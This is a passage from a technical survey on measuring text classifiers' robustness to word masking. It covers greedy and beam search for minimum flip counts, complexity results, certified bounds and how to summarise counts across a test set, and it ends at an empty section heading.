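Both greedy searches now mask c, d and e, which lowers the score from 1.95 to −0.75. Restoring any one of them flips the label back, with a score of 0.25 for c, 0.15 for d and 0.05 for e, so pruning restores nothing and the count remains 3. But masking only a and b gives −0.05, so k* is still 2. Pruning cannot get from c, d and e to that pair because it never masks a new word.

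The set of c, d and e is therefore minimal but not the smallest possible, like "decent" and "food" in the restaurant review. Pruning does not guarantee even a minimal set in Martens and Provost's sense, because it tests restoring only one word at a time. In a real encoder, restoring two words together might preserve the flip even though restoring either one alone undoes it. Checking every smaller non-empty subset of a ten-word set takes 1,022 classifier calls. This check is unnecessary if masking more words never undoes a flip.

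*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, uses "minimal" more loosely. It defines the fraction of tokens needed for a flip through "the minimal set of top-ranked tokens", meaning the shortest stretch from the top of a given ranking that produces a flip. In the four-word example, this set would contain all four words under leave-one-out, although two of them are unnecessary.

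### How much of the count comes from the ranking

Zhou and Shah compared word rankings on one RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences, which averaged 19 words. For each ranking, they deleted words in ranked order until the label flipped and recorded the share of words deleted, counting texts that never flipped as 100%.

| Ranking | Average share of words deleted before the flip | Texts that flip when the top word is deleted |
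|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3% | 3.4% |
| Gradient (length only) | 54.5% | 10.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| SHAP | 36.1% | 23.0% |
| LIME | 28.1% | 25.5% |

A ranking found by beam search, which keeps several partial rankings at once, scored 25.2%, slightly better than LIME. The classifier and the sentences are the same in every row, so the differences come from the rankings alone. In a 19-word sentence, 54.5% is about ten words and 28.1% is about five.

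Leave-one-out has the highest figure in the last column, and Zhou and Shah prove that no other ranking can beat it there. With two labels, this is because the word whose deletion most lowers the predicted label's probability will flip the prediction if any single word can. The guarantee doesn't extend to flips that need several words, and leave-one-out does worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on the average share deleted. Redundant evidence probably explains part of this, since LIME and SHAP score a word with various other words missing.

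*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) shows how much changing the attention score can change the count. Chrysostomou and Aletras placed an attention layer on top of five kinds of encoder, including BERT and recurrent networks. Such a layer adds up the words' vectors hᵢ, each multiplied by an attention weight αᵢ. Because hᵢ already contains information from the surrounding words, αᵢ may carry little information about word i itself. They therefore multiplied each term by a second score sᵢ that depends on the word but not its context, so the layer computes the sum of hᵢαᵢsᵢ. In the simplest version, the model learns one weight for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's input vector by it, and adds up the elements of the result to get sᵢ.

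They then deleted tokens in order of attention weight times gradient until the label changed. On ADR, a set of tweets about adverse drug reactions, the average fraction deleted was 0.77 with ordinary attention and 0.34 with the simplest version of the new score. For a tweet of average length, 22 words, that is about 17 words compared with seven or eight. On hospital records averaging 2,180 words, the number of tokens deleted fell from 220 to 44. The classifiers were about as accurate as before. If the fraction measured robustness, the change would have made the tweet classifiers less than half as robust.

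However, Chrysostomou and Aletras trained separate classifiers for the new score, so the drop from 0.77 to 0.34 reflects a different model as well as a different ranking. Their results for ordinary attention isolate the effect of the ranking, because they applied several rankings to the same trained classifiers. The table gives the average fraction of tokens deleted before the prediction changed on SST film-review sentences, for one of their two types of attention layer.

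| Encoder | Leave-one-out | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Feed-forward network (MLP) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

With leave-one-out, the feed-forward network needs more deletions than BERT and would seem more robust, but with either gradient method, BERT needs more than twice as many as the feed-forward network. Which encoder seems more robust can therefore depend on the ranking used. Since every greedy flip count is an upper bound on k*, it is safer to run several rankings on each text and keep the lowest count.

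The count depends on the label the classifier gives to an empty text, however good the ranking is. Partly for this reason, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) considers flip-based measures less effective for judging attribution methods than measures based on the classifier's output probabilities.

### Ties, stop words and stopping rules

The way a program breaks ties can also change the count. In the four-word example, SHAP gave a count of 2 or 3 depending on the tie-break. Exact ties are common when a classifier is so confident that no single mask changes its probability after rounding. Using the raw label scores, before the network converts them to probabilities, avoids many of these ties. For the rest, a fixed rule such as "leftmost first" makes the result repeatable but favours words near the start of the text. Repeating the procedure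 with random tie-breaking shows how much the count varies.

Many programs skip stop words, a fixed list of frequent words such as "the" and "of". Yoo and colleagues never changed them. Skipping stop words saves model calls, but it also removes sets of words from the search, so the smallest count among the remaining sets can be higher than k* but never lower. Lists of stop words often include "not", which can decide the label of a review. Even words without sentiment can affect an encoder's output. In the example from Crothers and colleagues, hiding "The" and "and" raised the positive score by 23 points. A report that gives a masking fraction should also state whether the text length includes stop words.

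Some searches reject masks that seem useless. Chen and Liu's static search keeps a word masked only if this lowers the confidence. In the four-word example, it would mask c and d, then try a and b in turn and restore each because masking it had no effect. It would record the text as one that never flips. Ramon and colleagues' search stops when the next word has a negative score, so it still masks words with a score of zero. With leave-one-out scores, it would reach a and b, but a search that required a positive score would stop after d.

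### How stable leave-one-out rankings are

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested whether leave-one-out picks the same top word after a small change to the text. They used BERT, RoBERTa and four large language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 200 texts from each of three datasets. The changes included swapping letters, deleting or reordering words, replacing words with synonyms, and translating the text into German and back.

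The top word changed in 47.5% of cases for BERT and 46.5% for RoBERTa, compared with 8.3% to 15.0% for the large language models. On long film reviews, it changed in about 60% of cases for both BERT and RoBERTa. The results were almost identical in cases where the predicted label stayed the same, so changed predictions do not explain the instability.

For the two encoders together, the top word changed in 83% of cases after random word deletions and 69% after local reordering, but in only about 3% after synonym replacement or back-translation. Deletion sometimes removes the top word itself, which makes a change unavoidable. But Zhang and colleagues deleted at most 20% of the words, so this cannot account for most of the changes after deletion.

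A typo can change which word ranks first without changing the flip count, for example when two words are almost equally important. Zhang and colleagues did not measure flip counts, but they compared the five highest-ranked words before and after each change. For the encoders, the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either averaged about 0.6, which corresponds to nearly four shared words out of five. A static search that needs five or more masks would therefore often mask mostly the same words in both versions of the text. Counts of one or two depend more on the exact order.

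Ties may partly explain the better figures for the large language models. Zhang and colleagues broke ties in favor of the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that deleting any one word leaves its probability unchanged, the first word always ranks highest, and the ranking appears perfectly stable. Restricting the comparison to unchanged labels does not rule this out. The language models were also at least 50 times larger than the encoders, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

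LIME did worse than leave-one-out in a smaller test on BERT with 180 cases from SST-2. Its top word changed in 74% of cases, compared with 59% for leave-one-out. In Zhou and Shah's comparison, however, LIME needed fewer deletions to flip the RoBERTa classifier. LIME draws its altered copies of the text at random, so two runs can rank the words differently and give different flip counts.

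## How far the greedy count can be from the true minimum

A greedy flip count can exceed the minimum flip count k* by almost the whole length of the text. Suppose that a text of 52 words contains two words of strong praise, a and b, and fifty weaker ones, c₁ to c₅₀. The classifier computes

score = 50(a or b) + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₅₀ − 50.05

and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The full text scores 49.95. Masking a and b together lowers this to −0.05, so k* is 2. Masking only one of them changes nothing, as in the four-word example, so a search guided by leave-one-out scores masks the weaker words first. The label flips only when all fifty are gone. Pruning doesn't help, because restoring any one of them raises the score to 0.95. A longer text of the same kind would make the gap larger still, so no fixed factor converts a greedy count into k*.

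Small counts are more reliable. A count of 1 is always exact. With two labels, an adaptive greedy count of 2 is also exact, because the first step would have found any single-word flip. If the count is 3, k* is either 2 or 3, and testing every pair of words determines which. For a text of 100 words, that takes 4,950 calls to the classifier.

### What an exact search costs

Proving that a count of k is the minimum requires ruling out every set of fewer than k words. The table shows how much work this takes for a 100-word text, assuming 1,000 classifier calls per second.

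| Count to confirm | Smaller sets to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,050 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 4.1 million | 68 minutes |
| 10 | 2.1 trillion | 67 years |

Finding k* is much easier for short texts. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in Zhou and Shah's comparison of rankings, has 524,287 non-empty sets of words, and checking them all would take less than nine minutes at the same speed. One could find k* for 300 such sentences in about two days and directly measure how far the greedy count is from it. For long reviews, finding k* would need an algorithm that avoids checking most of the sets.

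Whether such an algorithm exists depends on the classifier. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study a problem they call "minimum change required". The problem is to determine, given a model, an input of zeros and ones, and a number k, whether changing at most k of the input's values can change the model's output.

Greedy search finds the true minimum for a perceptron, as for other linear models, because the model adds up fixed weights. The minimum is also easy to find for a decision tree, by working up from the leaves and recording at each node the fewest changes that lead to a leaf with the other label. Following the branch the input already takes adds no changes, and taking the other branch adds one. Both methods take time proportional to the size of the model.

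Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks with at least one layer between input and output. Checking a proposed set of changes is quick, but an algorithm that always found the answer quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

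The proof uses one of those problems, vertex cover, which is to choose the fewest points in a graph so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. Barceló and colleagues build a network with one input per point. All inputs start at 0, and the output changes only when every line has a 1 on at least one end. The smallest set of inputs that changes the output when set to 1 is therefore a smallest vertex cover.

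The proof was not written for masking, but it carries over if 1 means "masked". Each line in the graph becomes a pair of words that supports the label only when both are visible, such as "never" and "boring" in a favourable review. The label stays the same as long as both words in at least one pair are visible, so changing it with the fewest masks means masking at least one word in every pair, which is the vertex cover problem.

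This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that k* is hard to find for any particular review, or that greedy search does badly on ordinary text. It also concerns multilayer perceptrons rather than BERT-type encoders. But an encoder contains multilayer perceptrons between its attention layers, so there is little reason to expect the problem to be easier for encoders.

### Exact counts and minimal sets in 2026

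*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) extends exact counts to random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the label. The method first converts the forest into logical formulas that describe which inputs belong to each class. It then uses these to derive another formula, which describes the properties of a given input that secure the decision.

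One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a patient is susceptible to a disease. It predicts that Susan is, because she is at least 55 and either has blood type A or is overweight. Undoing a single condition takes one change. Undoing "X and Y" takes as many changes as whichever part needs fewer, and undoing "X or Y" takes the sum for both parts, provided that they share no feature. For Susan, the count is the smaller of 1 and 1 + 1, so changing her age group is enough.

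Ji and Darwiche computed exact counts for forests trained on 19 datasets with 4 to 34 features, and the average counts ranged from 1.00 to 1.90 features. An exact count is also the tightest possible certificate. For example, a count of 2 proves that no single change can flip the decision.

None of the datasets contained text, and the forests were small, with 9 to 100 trees. Even so, the conversion took an average of 53 minutes per class on one dataset with only 13 features. A forest that classifies documents by their words could have thousands of features. In these counts, a feature can also change to any other value, whereas a masked word has only one possible replacement, so counts for masking could be higher.

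A second line of work involves finding minimal sets rather than minimum ones. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) builds on a known link between these sets and sufficient sets, which guarantee the label whatever values the other features take.

In the toy restaurant review, the label stays positive if "great" and "decent" both stay visible, whatever else is masked. The same is true of "great" and "food". A set of masks that flips the label must therefore include at least one word from each pair. The minimal sets that do so are the two already described, "great" alone and "decent" with "food". In general, k* is the size of the smallest set that shares a word with every sufficient set.

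This gives a lower bound on k*. If a text has three sufficient sets with no words in common, flipping its label takes at least three masks. But proving that a set is sufficient is hard. Barceló and colleagues show that for multilayer perceptrons this is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard as the original problem.

Ignatiev and colleagues also consider listing every input that flips the decision with the fewest possible changes. They judge that this takes a lot of computation, and is sometimes infeasible when features can take infinitely many values. They instead propose explanations that specify some features to change and others to keep, so that the prediction changes whatever values the remaining features take. They computed these for tree ensembles and neural networks, and report that they generally require no more changes than counterfactuals found by popular methods. But the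 explanations need not be the smallest possible, so the number of changes is again only an upper bound on the minimum.

### A guarantee for greedy search, and its conditions

Greedy search has a guarantee when each change has less effect the more changes have already been made. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) study attacks that replace up to m words to raise the score of a chosen wrong label. They prove that finding the best replacements is NP-hard in general.

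Let F(S) be the highest score that an attacker can reach by changing some or all of the words in a set S. F never falls as S grows, because the attacker can leave the extra words alone. F is submodular if

F(X ∪ {w}) − F(X) ≥ F(Y ∪ {w}) − F(Y)

for every word w outside Y and every set X contained in Y. In other words, adding w to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. If F is submodular, greedy search with m words reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest score that any m words can reach.

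Suppose the wrong label's score starts at 0 and the best m words raise it to F*. At any point in the search, adding all m of those words would close the remaining gap to F*. By submodularity, the gains from adding each word alone sum to at least that gap, so at least one word closes at least 1/m of it. Greedy search picks a word that does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap, and m steps leave at most (1 − 1/m)^m, or less than 1/e, of the original gap.

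The guarantee applies to the score reached with a fixed number of words, whereas a flip count is the number of words needed to reach a fixed score. Suppose that a flip requires a score of 0.5 and that the best five words reach 0.6. Greedy search is guaranteed a score of only 0.40 after five steps, 0.499 after eight, and 0.52 after nine. So even for a submodular classifier, greedy search might need nine words to flip a prediction that the best five would flip.

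Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network over words, without the usual dropout and softmax steps. Its windows must not overlap, its output weights must not be negative, and no allowed replacement may lower any filter's response. The other is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. Two of its weights must be positive, and its activation function must rise at a rate that never increases.

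A fine-tuned encoder meets neither set of conditions. It passes on hundreds of numbers for each token, and its attention layers let the effect of one word depend on all the others. Redundant evidence is enough to break submodularity, which requires that masking a word never has a larger effect after other words are masked. In the four-word example, masking b lowers the score by 0 while a is visible but by 2 once a is masked. The guarantee therefore gives no bound on how far an encoder's greedy count can be above k*.

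Experiments in the same study suggest that the gap matters in practice. Lei and colleagues compared ordinary greedy search, which replaces one word at a time, with a search that uses gradients to select up to five words and tries combinations of their replacements. Both could replace up to 20% of the words and used the same lists of paraphrases. The table shows how often each attack on a convolutional network succeeded.

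| Texts | One word at a time | Up to five words together |
|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails (spam filtering) | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 55.9% |

On the news articles, ordinary greedy search missed a successful attack within the limit for at least 17% of the texts. These attacks replace words rather than mask them, so the gap may differ for flip counts.

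### Beam search

Beam search reduces the risk of an early mistake by keeping several candidates. It masks each word alone and keeps the B most promising results, where B is the beam width. It then tries masking each remaining word, one at a time, in each of these candidates, keeps the best B results overall, and repeats until the label flips. With B = 1, this is adaptive greedy.

In the five-word example where pruning could not get below three words, beam search with a width of four finds the true minimum of two. The first step keeps c, d, e and a, although masking a alone has no effect. The second step masks b along with a, which flips the label. The 52-word example needs a width of 51, because all fifty weaker words rank ahead of a.

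In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) measured how wide a beam the search needs on real classifiers. They searched for the word orders that give the highest and lowest AOPC, which is the average fall in a model's output as one masks the words in order. Their twelve models were based on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2.

For texts of up to 12 tokens, an exhaustive search tried every masking order. Twelve tokens have 479 million orders, but a flip count would need only the 4,095 non-empty sets, since the order of masking doesn't affect the final text. A beam search of width 5 ranked the models and attribution methods almost exactly as the exhaustive search did.

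Longer texts have no exact answer to compare with, so Edin and colleagues doubled the beam width until the limits stopped changing. A beam of 5 was enough for Yelp, IMDB, SST-2 and SNLI, but AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, needed 1,000. The median AG News text had only 37 words, compared with 132 for IMDB, so length does not explain the difference. They suspect that on AG News several words must be masked together before the prediction changes, but they did not test this.

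Beam search takes roughly B × N² model calls for a text of N tokens and a beam of width B. For 37 tokens, that is about 6,800 calls with a beam of 5 and 1.4 million with a beam of 1,000. Even if the limit stops changing as the beam widens, it may still be wrong, because a much wider beam could find a smaller set of words to mask.

These results can't be converted directly into flip counts, because AOPC averages over all the masks, while a flip depends on the first few. But they suggest that a greedy count is less reliable on AG News than on IMDB. Running a wider beam on a sample of texts would show how much the counts fall.

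### Why the gap can differ between models

Edin and colleagues use two small models to show how the structure of a classifier limits the result. Both take four features, each equal to 1 if visible and 0 if masked:

- OR model: 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)
- AND model: 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

Both output 1 when everything is visible. The last column of the table adds a flip count, assuming the label changes when the output falls below 0.5.

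| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC | Minimum flip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.325 | 0.6 | 2 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 | 1 |

The AND model's label flips when either x₁ or x₂ is masked, so greedy search finds the minimum of 1 on its first step. In the OR model, masking any single feature leaves the output unchanged, so the first choice is a four-way tie. If the search starts with x₁, it finds the minimum of 2. If it starts with x₃, it masks x₄ next because that lowers the output by 0.3, and the label doesn't flip until all four features are masked, which makes the greedy count twice the minimum.

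Trained encoders differ in a similar way. On the short Yelp reviews, exhaustive search gave an average upper limit on AOPC of about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model. An AOPC of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, because the RoBERTa model was trained on IMDB film reviews and the BERT model on Yelp reviews.

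To make such scores comparable, Edin and colleagues rescale them:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. The equation in the main text has the upper limit in the numerator, apparently by mistake, since no score could then be above zero. A score of 1 means the ranking did as well as the best order found, and 0 means it did as badly as the worst.

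On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalized value of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data, so its ranking was much further from the best order for RoBERTa. If flip counts behave the same way, a static greedy search overstates k* more for this RoBERTa model than for the BERT model. RoBERTa would then seem more robust partly because the search did worse on it.

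Edin and colleagues did not measure flip counts, but they suspect a similar weakness there, since a model that relies on fewer words needs fewer removals. For flip counts, though, part of that difference is real, because a model that relies on one word has a lower k* than one that relies on ten. Only the part that comes from the search needs correcting.

### Lower bounds from random masking

Beam search can only lower the upper bound on k*. Certificates give lower bounds but are hard to obtain for encoders. One approach computes the range of values each layer could produce under any allowed change to the input. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, note that these ranges become loose and that the approach scales poorly to networks as large as BERT.

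Their own method, RanMASK, builds a new classifier, called a smoothed classifier, around the encoder. It makes many copies of a text, masks most of the words in each copy at random, has the encoder label every copy, and predicts the most frequent label. The encoder, called the base classifier, learns from texts masked in the same way.

Suppose that a text has h words, that each copy leaves k of them visible, and that an attacker has changed d words. If a copy hides all d changed words, it is identical to the copy of the original text with the same words visible, so the base classifier must give both the same label. The probability that a random copy hides all the changes is

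C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. Let Δ be 1 minus this probability. In the worst case, every copy that shows a changed word switches to another label. The original label's share of the copies therefore falls by at most Δ. If its share on the original text was p and p − Δ is still above 0.5, the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change.

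A text of 20 words with 2 left visible has 190 possible pairs of visible words. If an attacker changes 2 words, 153 of these pairs include neither, so a random mask hides both changes with probability 153/190, or 0.805. Δ, the probability that at least one change stays visible, is then 0.195. If the original label has a share of at least 0.75 before the attack, it keeps at least 0.555 afterward, so no change to two words can flip the prediction. With 3 changed words, only 136 pairs avoid them all, so Δ rises to 0.284 and the guaranteed share falls to 0.466, which is too low to certify the prediction against three changed words.

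The same formula explains why the method masks so much. If half of the 20 words stay visible, a single changed word appears in half of the copies. Δ is then 0.5, so even a label with a share of 100% cannot be certified for one change. With 2 words visible, a text of this length can be certified for at most five changes.

Zeng and colleagues use a tighter bound. A copy that shows a changed word can lose the original label only if it had that label before. They therefore replace Δ with βΔ, where β is the share of such copies that had the original label. They set β to roughly p in their experiments. In the example above, this would certify three changed words, since 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.284 is 0.537.

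However, this estimate of β averages over random choices of the changed words, whereas an attacker would choose the important ones. Copies that show an important word probably have the original label more often than average, which would make the true β larger and the bound weaker. The simplest bound sets β to 1, which avoids this problem.

They tested RanMASK with RoBERTa on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. For each text, they classified 5,000 masked copies and calculated a lower limit for p with 95% confidence. The table shows how many changed words they could certify for the median text, counting misclassified texts as failures.

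| Dataset | Words masked | Accuracy on original texts | Median certified words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| SST-2 | 70% | 83.3% | 2 |

Heavier masking certifies robustness to more word changes but lowers accuracy, especially for sentiment, where a masked adjective may be the only evidence. On SST-2, training failed with 90% of the words masked. The five words certified on AG News are about 11% of the median text.

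A certificate for five words covers any replacement, including the placeholder, so k* is at least 6 for the smoothed classifier. An ordinary RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same news items could still change its label after one word is masked.

Bounding k* from both above and below would require running the greedy search on the smoothed classifier as well. Each of that classifier's predictions took 1,000 encoder calls in the certification experiments, so the 956 predictions that adaptive greedy needs for a 100-word text with a count of ten would take almost a million.

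## From single texts to a score for a model

A greedy search gives one count per text. To compare classifiers, researchers reduce the counts for a whole test set to a single number. Two common ways of doing this can rank two models in opposite orders.

### The summaries in use

Suppose that a test set has N texts, that text i has nᵢ words, and that its label flips after cᵢ masks.

| Summary | Formula |
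|---|---|
| Mean count | (1/N) Σ cᵢ |
| Mean masking fraction | (1/N) Σ cᵢ/nᵢ |
| Median | Middle value of cᵢ or cᵢ/nᵢ |
| Share flipped within a masking budget b | F(b) = (number of texts with cᵢ ≤ b) / N |
| Fidelity | 1 − (1/N) Σ cᵢ/nᵢ |

Papers name these scores differently. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the mean fraction "Decision Flip - Fraction of Tokens", and they call F(1), the share of texts that flip when the top-ranked token is removed, "Decision Flip - Most Informative Token". The 2025 survey *Towards Transparent AI* still defines both. Crothers and colleagues report "fidelity". Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, report "infidelity", which is the mean fraction as a percentage. A fidelity of 78% is the same result as an infidelity of 22%. Both terms come from research on explanations, so a classifier that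 keeps its label after more words are masked gets a worse score.

For example, models A and B might classify the same five texts of ten words each. Model A's predictions flip after 1, 2, 2 and 5 masks on four of the texts and never flip on the fifth. Model B's predictions flip after 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 masks.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Seems more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fraction, never-flipping text counted as fully masked | 0.40 | 0.34 | A |
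| Mean fraction, never-flipping text left out | 0.25 | 0.34 | B |
| Median fraction | 0.20 | 0.30 | B |
| Share flipped within 2 masks | 60% | 0% | B |
| Share flipped within 5 masks | 80% | 100% | A |

Model A has three fragile texts and one whose prediction masking cannot change, while all of model B's texts are in between. Which model is preferable depends on whether one cares more about the fragile texts or the resistant ones.

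Model A's median is 0.20 with or without the text that never flips, which is a good reason to report the median. But a median can hide large differences among the higher counts. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) compared search methods on a neural network that predicts the gender of Facebook users. The median count was 4 features for a best-first search and 3 for a LIME-based search, but the means were 8.34 and 3.55.

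A small budget has a different weakness, since most texts may not flip within it. For one type of attention layer, Chrysostomou and Aletras found that removing the top token flipped only 8.2% of texts on average, or 11.8% with the simplest version of their new score. F(1) does not measure how the other texts, roughly nine in ten, differ from one another.

### Tracking probability instead of the label

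AOPC, the measure behind Edin and colleagues' beam-search results, is short for "area over the perturbation curve" and tracks the probability of the original label. Nguyen uses this version, averaged over all texts:

AOPC = (1/(K + 1)) Σₖ₌₁ᴷ [p(x) − p(x without its k top-ranked words)].

Here p is the probability of the label that the classifier assigned to the full text, and K is a fixed number of removals, 10 in Nguyen's experiments. Edin and colleagues remove words until none are left and divide by the number of words, so their values are not directly comparable with Nguyen's.

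AOPC and flip counts can give opposite rankings of how sensitive two classifiers are to masking. Suppose one mask lowers a two-label classifier's probability for the originally predicted label from 0.99 to 0.55, and masking more words doesn't change it further. The label never flips, but AOPC in the second version is 0.44. If another classifier's probability starts at 0.55, drops to 0.45 after one mask and stays there, its flip count is 1 but its AOPC is only 0.10.

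The two measures also ranked attribution methods differently in Nguyen's experiments. For the neural network on posts about Christianity and atheism, leave-one-out had the best AOPC at 0.1422, followed by the gradient ranking at 0.1418 and LIME at 0.1391. But leave-one-out came last on the average fraction of words deleted before the flip, with 0.27 compared with 0.26 for LIME and 0.22 for gradients. Its difference from LIME was not statistically significant. A likely reason for the different rankings is that AOPC covered only the first ten deleted words, while many labels flipped later.

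Unlike a flip count, AOPC gives a value for texts whose prediction never flips. It can also test whether a method has found the words that count against a label, because removing those words should raise the label's probability. But AOPC depends on how a model scales its probabilities. Doubling all of a classifier's raw label scores can turn a probability of 0.88 into 0.98 without changing any predictions. For a given masking order, the flip counts stay the same, but AOPC changes.

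Some researchers combine the two approaches by measuring the area under a curve of flips instead of probabilities. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time, records the flip probability at each of 20 steps, and computes the area under that curve. According to the paper, a method that scores tokens by their effect on probability should have an advantage when the test also measures probability, and this advantage may shrink when the test counts flips.

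If each text counts as flipped from its first flip onward, the exact area under the curve equals the fidelity score. For model A, no texts have flipped until 10% of the words are masked. The share of flipped texts is then 20% until a fifth of the words are masked, 60% until half are, and 80% after that. The area is 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.60, or 1 minus the mean fraction of 0.40. Curves of very different shapes can have the same area, so the curve contains more information than its area.

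### Texts that never flip

Crothers and colleagues count a text whose prediction never flips as fully masked, the maximum penalty under their fidelity score, whereas Serrano and Smith leave such texts out. One can convert between the two averages if a study reports the share of texts that never flip. If m is the mean fraction masked when these texts count as 1, and q is their share, then the mean over the remaining texts is (m − q)/(1 − q). For model A this gives (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.25.

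Leaving texts out can hide a method's failures. Ramon and colleagues compared median counts only on cases where every method had found a flip. On their dataset of behaviour related to fraud, the SHAP-based search found a flip for only 75% of cases under the neural network. All the failures had more than 12 active features (the equivalent of words in a text), so the comparison covered only small cases. On those, every method, including a random one, had a median of 1. The failures were visible only because they also reported the share of cases explained.

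Counting the text as fully masked is also a problem, because a ten-word text whose prediction never changes then gets the same value as one whose prediction changes on the tenth mask. Medical researchers have a similar difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They know only that these patients survived at least that long, and they call such observations censored. Survival analysis uses this partial information without assuming a date of death.

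Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied this approach to conversations in which a user keeps challenging a language model's correct answer. The event is the first wrong answer, and a conversation with no wrong answer after eight rounds is censored. The same formulas work for masks. Let h(b) be the share of texts flipping at mask b among those that have not flipped before it. The share still unflipped after b masks is then

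S(b) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(b)).

For model A, h(1) is 1/5 and h(2) is 2/4, so S(2) = 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.40. No text flips at mask 3 or 4, and one of the remaining two flips at mask 5, so S(5) is 0.20. When the search has tested every text up to b masks, S(b) equals 1 − F(b).

When some searches stop early, it matters why a text has no recorded flip. Ramon and colleagues' best-first search stopped after 50 iterations and found a flip for only 70% of the Facebook users under the neural network, compared with 93% for the LIME-based search. Many of the unexplained cases therefore had a flip that a longer search could have found. Standard survival methods assume that cases which drop out would have gone on to flip at the same rate as those still under test. This may be reasonable if searches hit a time limit at random, but hard texts are the most likely to hit one. The assumption makes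 no sense for a text with no words left to mask, which should stay in the denominator as unflipped at every larger budget.

If we plot F(b) for every budget b, we don't need to assign a value to texts whose prediction never flips. The table lists the plot's points for the two models.

| Masking budget | Model A flipped | Model B flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
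| 4 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 to 10 | 80% | 100% |

The curves cross at three masks, so anyone who claims that one model is more robust must state the maximum number of masks allowed. Model A's curve levels off at 80% because its predictions for the other 20% of texts never change. A study should report that share next to any mean, along with the masking order, which affects the share.

### Which texts go into the average

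Long texts usually have higher counts because they contain more evidence to mask, but dividing by length can overcorrect. A fraction of 0.10 means two words in the film-review sentences that Chrysostomou and Aletras used, which average 20 words, and 218 words in their hospital records. The score also depends on whether one averages the fractions for each text or divides total masks by total words. If the prediction flips after 5 masks in a 10-word text and after 10 masks in a 190-word text, the first method gives 0.28 and the second gives 0.075, because the long text contributes most of the words. Reporting counts and fractions separately for short and long texts avoids this choice.

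Text length affects AOPC as well. If one word alone determines the prediction, a method that ranks it second gets 80% of the best possible AOPC on a 5-word text but 99% on a 100-word text. Edin and colleagues suspect that long texts contain many words the model does not use, which would make both good and bad scores on those texts harder to interpret.

Initial confidence is harder to correct for. The link Nguyen found between confidence and count in film reviews was weaker but still present when words were masked in random order, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Comparing models only on texts where they are equally confident would remove this effect, but it could also remove a real difference, since one model may be more confident because it has found more evidence. Plotting counts against confidence for each model is better than adjusting the average.

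Results by predicted class can matter more than either. A classifier of toxic comments might label an empty text "not toxic", never flip on comments it labels "not toxic", and flip on those it labels "toxic" once a fifth of their words are masked. If it labels 90% of the test comments "not toxic", the mean fraction is 0.92, counting texts that never flip as fully masked. If it labels half of them "not toxic", the mean is 0.60 for the same classifier. The first case is close to the Wikipedia comments that Crothers and colleagues used, about 91% of which are not toxic. They point out that deleting words from such a comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. Ramon and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only texts that the model assigned to the class of interest, so their averages do not describe the other class.

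Whether to include wrong predictions depends on the purpose. Serrano and Smith include them because an explanation of a wrong answer can still be accurate. Li, Krishnan and Padman keep only conversations that start with a correct answer, because they want to know when a model switches away from one. For robustness, excluding wrong predictions usually makes more sense, because a change from a wrong label to the right one does no harm. But if each model is scored only on its own correct predictions, the two averages cover different texts. Using only the texts that both models label correctly solves this but drops the hardest ones, so accuracy on the full test set should be reported too.

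### Comparing two models on the same texts

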